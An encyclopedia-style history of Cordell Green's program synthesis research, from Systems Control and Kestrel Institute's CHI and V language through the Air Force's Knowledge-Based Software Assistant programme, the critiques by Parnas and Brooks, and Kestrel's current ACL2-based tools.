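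According to the contract report, work at Systems Control began on 27 November 1978, four months before the parties signed the contract on 23 March 1979. McCune's date for the end of the Stanford funding can still be right, because the two arrangements overlapped. In his thesis of October 1979, which Stanford and Systems Control issued jointly, he acknowledged support from both DARPA contracts.

"The whole lab" can only mean Green's group, because his project was only one of five in the laboratory's 1978 report. Nine people wrote the Systems Control report: Green, Robert Drazovich, Richard Gabriel, Elaine Kant, Beverly Kedzierski, Brian McCune, Jorge Phillips, Steve Tappel and Stephen Westfold. All but Drazovich and Kedzierski had been in the Stanford group. Barstow had become an assistant professor at Yale.

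Kedzierski worked on getting PSI's modules to run together, while Gabriel and Kant extended their own. Phillips designed a language for CHI, PSI's planned successor. McCune managed the computing facilities, including a new machine partly funded by DARPA. It could run software for the PDP-10, the type of computer the group had used at Stanford.

The contract also gave the group a military application, a program that would group sounds picked up in the ocean by their source, such as a ship's engine. Drazovich wrote the rules for recognising related sounds, and Westfold looked for ways to turn them into an efficient program. Tappel studied a simpler task, listing every possible way to divide a set into groups. Green and colleagues concluded that even this was too difficult for an automatic system without extensive knowledge of such divisions and of the algorithms for producing them.

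Systems Control already had a group working on detecting submarines from sound. Edward Feigenbaum, who had started that project, said at the 2018 meeting that it was there because Stanford did not allow classified research. Neither he nor McCune gave this as Green's reason for leaving Stanford.

In late 1979, McCune and three others left Systems Control to start Advanced Decision Systems, with Edison Tse of Stanford as the fifth founder. Each founder put in $10,000. McCune recalled that they wanted to build decision-making systems by combining AI with older techniques such as control theory and operations research. Their first project was to identify ships from radar images. Green had a proposal on a similar subject pending at Systems Control that summer. He stayed at Systems Control and continued to develop CHI with Phillips.

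## The founding of Kestrel Institute and its first research programme

Green founded Kestrel Institute in 1981 and took the CHI project with him from Systems Control. Douglas Smith, Gordon Kotik and Stephen Westfold published a summary of the project in 1985, and HOPL's *CHI*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of programming languages, reprints long extracts from it. According to the summary, the project ran from 1978 to mid-1984, with the first three years at Systems Control and the rest at Kestrel. Systems Control had also used the institute's address, 1801 Page Mill Road in Palo Alto.

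Many of the staff came from there too. Kestrel Institute's list of Green's publications includes two reports from 1981. Green, Jorge Phillips, Westfold, Thomas Pressburger, Beverly Kedzierski, S. Angebranndt and B. Mont-Reynaud wrote both, with Steve Tappel on the August report and D. Chapiro on the November one. Of these nine people, Green, Phillips, Westfold, Kedzierski and Tappel had also helped write the 1979 Systems Control report.

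Kestrel was a nonprofit, but it depended on government contracts, as Green's group had at Systems Control. The Air Force awarded it a contract with a fiscal year 1981 number.

### CHI and the language V

PSI had been a set of modules that passed a program from one to the next. CHI was a programming environment whose tools all worked on one shared store of information, called the knowledge base. The knowledge base held the program at every stage of its construction, the transformation rules that turned one stage into the next, and descriptions of CHI's own parts. Phillips and Green had written about such "self-described" environments at Systems Control in June 1980, before Kestrel existed.

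Smith and colleagues wanted to spare programmers from choosing every detail by hand. An ordinary compiler translates each kind of data structure in one fixed way, however the program uses it. Programmers who need speed therefore make their own choices, which soon obscure the program's purpose. In CHI, programmers could write using sets and mappings. As in PSI, the system could then turn one set into a list and another into a hash table, and the programmer could help with the choice.

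This required a wide-spectrum language, which can express every stage of a program from specification to executable code. A half-finished program might contain both an abstract set and a concrete array, so the language had to include both. Kestrel's language, V, drew on Pascal and compiled into Lisp, according to HOPL's *V*.

At its most abstract level, V had a construct called "satisfy", which let a programmer state a condition for CHI to make true. This raised the frame problem, the difficulty of stating what an action leaves unchanged, which Green had also met in 1969. For example, if the condition is that the variable I belongs to the set of local variables of program P, CHI could meet it by replacing the set with one that contains only I. To prevent this, V's designers adopted a general convention that whatever was true before stays true unless it conflicts with the new condition. CHI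 therefore adds I to the set and leaves the other variables alone.

No compiler could handle every possible use of "satisfy". For example, a user could ask for a way to determine whether any given program will eventually stop. This is the halting problem, and no program can solve it in all cases. The developers wrote rules for the small changes they had in mind and added more as new uses came up.

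Each transformation rule in V had a precondition and a postcondition. Take PSI's step of replacing a set with a mapping that assigns "true" to each member. A simple rule for updating the rest of the program might have this form:

- **Precondition:** an expression tests whether x belongs to S, and S has become a mapping.
- **Postcondition:** the expression looks up x in the mapping.

If CHI finds a part of the program that fits the precondition, it changes that part to fit the postcondition. Often several rules apply to the same part, and each leads to a different program. CHI could record the state of the knowledge base before making a choice, then go back and try another. Smith and colleagues believed that for many applications a machine could find better implementations this way than a person could, because a person has time to explore only a few.

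### The compiler that compiled itself

CHI did not interpret these rules directly. A component called the rule compiler first translated them into Lisp, and this was the part of CHI that the group used to produce itself. The process had four steps:

1. The group wrote a rule compiler by hand in Lisp.
2. They realised that compiling a rule is itself a series of transformations, so they described the compiler as a set of rules. The code that controlled the order of the steps stayed in Lisp at first, and they later rewrote it in V.
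3. CHI translated this description into Lisp, which gave them a new rule compiler.
4. The new compiler could translate its own description. When someone added a rule that produced better code, it could sometimes compile a faster version of itself.

Step 4 reverses a common problem with knowledge-based systems, which tend to slow down as people add rules because there are more to consider.

In the extracts in HOPL, Smith and colleagues reported that the V version of the rule compiler was five to ten times shorter than the Lisp version, and easier to understand and maintain. They gave the same ratio for CHI's system code in general, and for a single rule compared with the step-by-step procedure the compiler made from it. These are the developers' own estimates. They come mostly from programs that manipulate other programs, a task the group had designed V for, so they don't show how much shorter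 other software, such as a payroll system, would be in V.

In *Knowledge-Based Programming Self Applied* (1982), Green and Westfold called the experiment a "modest application" of machine intelligence to a real programming problem. People had written both the rule compiler's description and the rules that turned it into Lisp, so CHI had not invented the compiler's design. The compiler's ability to compile itself did not show that it was correct, because a faulty rule could introduce an error into the new compiler, which could then pass it on to other programs.

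A company called Reasoning Systems turned these ideas into a commercial product, REFINE. By 1985 Kestrel had replaced its CHI prototypes with REFINE, and Reasoning Systems used only REFINE to develop REFINE itself. Kotik, who had designed CHI's component for choosing data structures, later worked at Reasoning Systems.

### A plan for the Air Force

From June 1982 to June 1983, Green led a study for the Rome Air Development Center (RADC), an Air Force laboratory in New York State, on how to apply this approach to very large military programs. In *Report on a Knowledge-Based Software Assistant*, Green, Luckham and colleagues (1983) considered programs of more than a million instructions, which took over a hundred programmers several years to write and then needed at least a decade of maintenance. They estimated that computer hardware had improved a thousandfold in 15 to 20 years, while attempts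 to solve the software problem had yielded about a twofold improvement.

They blamed the practice of maintaining finished code. When programmers optimise a program, they replace simple operations with complicated ones and make one part rely on facts about another, and they seldom write down why. A maintainer then has to work out the reasons from the code, and a small change in one place may cause a fault elsewhere.

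Green and colleagues proposed to maintain the specification instead. Developers would write it in a formal language that a computer could run, though slowly, so that users could try it and correct it. They would then choose how to implement each part. The assistant would carry out their choices with transformation rules and record each decision and the reason for it. To change the program later, they would change the specification and have the assistant "replay" the recorded steps, revising only those that no longer worked.

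Suppose, for example, that the specification requires a program to return the items of a list so that each is less than or equal to the next. The developer has decided to use insertion sort, to keep everything in one array, and to stop looking for an item's place on reaching a larger item. If the user then wants descending order, a maintainer working on the finished code would have to find every comparison that depends on the direction and reverse it.

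With replay, the developer changes "less than or equal to" to "greater than or equal to" in the specification. The first two decisions work in either direction, so the assistant repeats them. The third does not, because the program should now stop at a smaller item. If the assistant has recorded only the step, the developer has to correct it. If it has also recorded the reason, that no later position could be right, it may be able to work out the new step itself. This is why Green and colleagues wanted a record of reasons as well as actions.

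Proving every transformation correct would guarantee that the finished program matched its specification, so developers would not need to test one against the other. They would still have to test the specification, since Green and colleagues expected its first version to be wrong in most cases.

The plan left out two of PSI's ambitions, fully automatic synthesis and descriptions in ordinary English. Green and colleagues thought a machine could carry out implementation decisions but could not yet be trusted to make them all. One decision often affects another, there were few good ways to compare the results, and even skilled designers made decisions in very different orders. They also argued that, at any given time, an expert with a machine's help can implement a more abstract language than a compiler can handle alone, so a project that insisted on full automation would have to settle for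 a less abstract one.

Their timetable covered 15 years. In the first three to five, contractors would build separate assistants for activities such as requirements, development and project management. They would combine these into working prototypes in the middle period, which Green and colleagues gave as 7–10 years in one place and 5–10 in another. By the end they would have a complete assistant and begin preparing it for general use.

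### What the programme delivered

The Air Force funded the plan, and Kestrel won contracts for the development, performance and project management assistants. Chase and Reubenstein reviewed the results for MITRE, a nonprofit that advises the US government, in *An Assessment of KBSA and a Look Towards the Future* (1992). Nine years after the 1983 report, contractors had built prototypes of most of the assistants, though none for testing or documentation. They had built the prototypes separately and were only then trying to connect them. Budget cuts had stopped the first project management contract early, and a lack of money had reduced the scope of the second phase.

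Kestrel's development assistant, the Kestrel Interactive Development System (KIDS), used REFINE as its wide-spectrum language. The user described the relevant concepts and laws, wrote a specification in those terms, and chose a general method from a menu, such as divide and conquer, which splits a problem into smaller ones and combines their solutions. KIDS adapted the method to the specification and then optimised the result. Its inference engine proved the facts that these steps required. Deduction was thus one of several tools in KIDS, whereas Green had relied on it entirely in QA3.

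Kestrel could also demonstrate replay. According to RADC's schedule for the programme's fourth annual conference, Allen Goldberg of Kestrel was to derive a program that computed the mean, variance and other elementary statistics of a sample, then change the specification and replay the derivation. Chase and Reubenstein called KIDS's replay limited because it matched the old and new versions by syntax. The derivations impressed them, but they noted that the problems were relatively small and considered it crucial to try larger ones.

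Chase and Reubenstein also had doubts about the central idea. Maintaining the specification was "a beautiful idea in theory", they wrote, but it required a machine to repeat the rest of the process automatically, and in practice a person still had to make many of the decisions. A change might therefore take much longer than an overnight recompilation, and the "astounding" productivity gains might not appear. They still expected large gains, partly because a record of past decisions would help maintainers understand the program.

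The programme continued through most of the 1990s. In *Empirical Evaluation of KBSA Technology*, Sasso assessed the technology's potential effect on productivity and quality for Andersen Consulting, which also built the last large version of the assistant. Faris, Benner and colleagues delivered the final report on that version, *Knowledged-Based Software Assistant Advanced Development Model (KBSA/ADM)*, in September 1998, 15 years after the original plan. An advanced development model is a prototype for trying out a technology. The programme had therefore produced an integrated prototype by its deadline, but the assistant was not yet in general use.

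The contractors' project meeting, first held in 1986, grew into the annual Automated Software Engineering conference, according to the Automated Software Engineering Conference's *On-line Bibliography*. Kestrel kept developing KIDS until 2001, and Kestrel Institute's *KIDS (Kestrel Interactive Development System) Project* reports that "dozens" of programs were derived with it.

### The objections of Parnas and Brooks

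While Kestrel was working on these prototypes, two prominent software engineers argued that automatic programming promised too much. One of them, David Parnas, had resigned in 1985 from a panel on computing for the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's proposed shield against nuclear missiles. In essays explaining why he thought nobody could build trustworthy software for the shield, he rejected automatic programming as a solution. He wrote that the term had always been a euphemism for programming in a higher-level language than programmers already had. People in the 1950s had indeed called assemblers and compilers automatic programming.

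V fits Parnas's description fairly well, since it was a higher-level language that CHI compiled. CHI chose between implementations according to use, which Smith and colleagues would have cited as a difference, but this made it a better compiler rather than something else. Green addressed the definition himself in "What is Program Synthesis?", a five-page article in the first issue of the *Journal of Automated Reasoning* in 1985. He and his co-authors had already dropped the most ambitious version of the idea by 1983, when they left fully automatic synthesis out of the Air Force plan.

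Parnas's other objection, which applies whatever the technique is called, was that nobody knew enough about a future missile attack to write a trustworthy specification. No method of deriving the program could make up for that. Green and colleagues had proposed to catch mistakes in a specification by letting users run it. This works if users can recognise a wrong result. It helps much less with missile defence, because the only realistic test would be a war.

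Frederick Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, took up Parnas's argument in his 1986 paper "No Silver Bullet". Brooks said that the hard part of software was deciding exactly what it should do and how its parts should fit together, and that writing the code was comparatively easy. He also thought that most specifications for automatic programming had to describe the method of solution, not just the problem. He allowed exceptions such as sorting, where a few parameters describe the problem and experts already know many methods and how to choose between them.

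QA3 and PSI had both been given sorting problems. KIDS went further, but Chase and Reubenstein described its field as combinatorial algorithms, where the problems are also compact and the methods well studied. The results up to 1992 therefore gave little reason to think Brooks was wrong about large systems. He and Green were closer than they might appear on where the effort would go, since the 1983 plan predicted that people would eventually spend most of their time defining requirements as machines did more of the rest.

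### Kestrel's present work

Kestrel now does much of its program synthesis inside ACL2, a theorem prover developed at the University of Texas at Austin. Its APT tools start from a specification written in ACL2's own language and transform it step by step, as CHI did. Each step produces a proof that the new version agrees with the old one, which ACL2 checks. Another tool, ATC, translates the result into C and generates a proof for that step as well. An error in a PSI or CHI rule could end up in the finished program, but if an APT transformation makes a mistake, ACL2 should reject the proof.

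By 2026, language models write a great deal of the world's software, working from the kind of informal English descriptions that Green had wanted PSI to accept. They don't have to derive the code through steps known to preserve its meaning, so programmers usually check it by reading and testing it, and tests cover only some of the possible inputs. A model can also write a proof for a prover such as ACL2 to check, so that nobody has to trust the model's reasoning. In 2025 Waldinger suggested having a language model assist a theorem prover, which would combine the two methods, but someone would still have to make sure that any axioms the model wrote were true.
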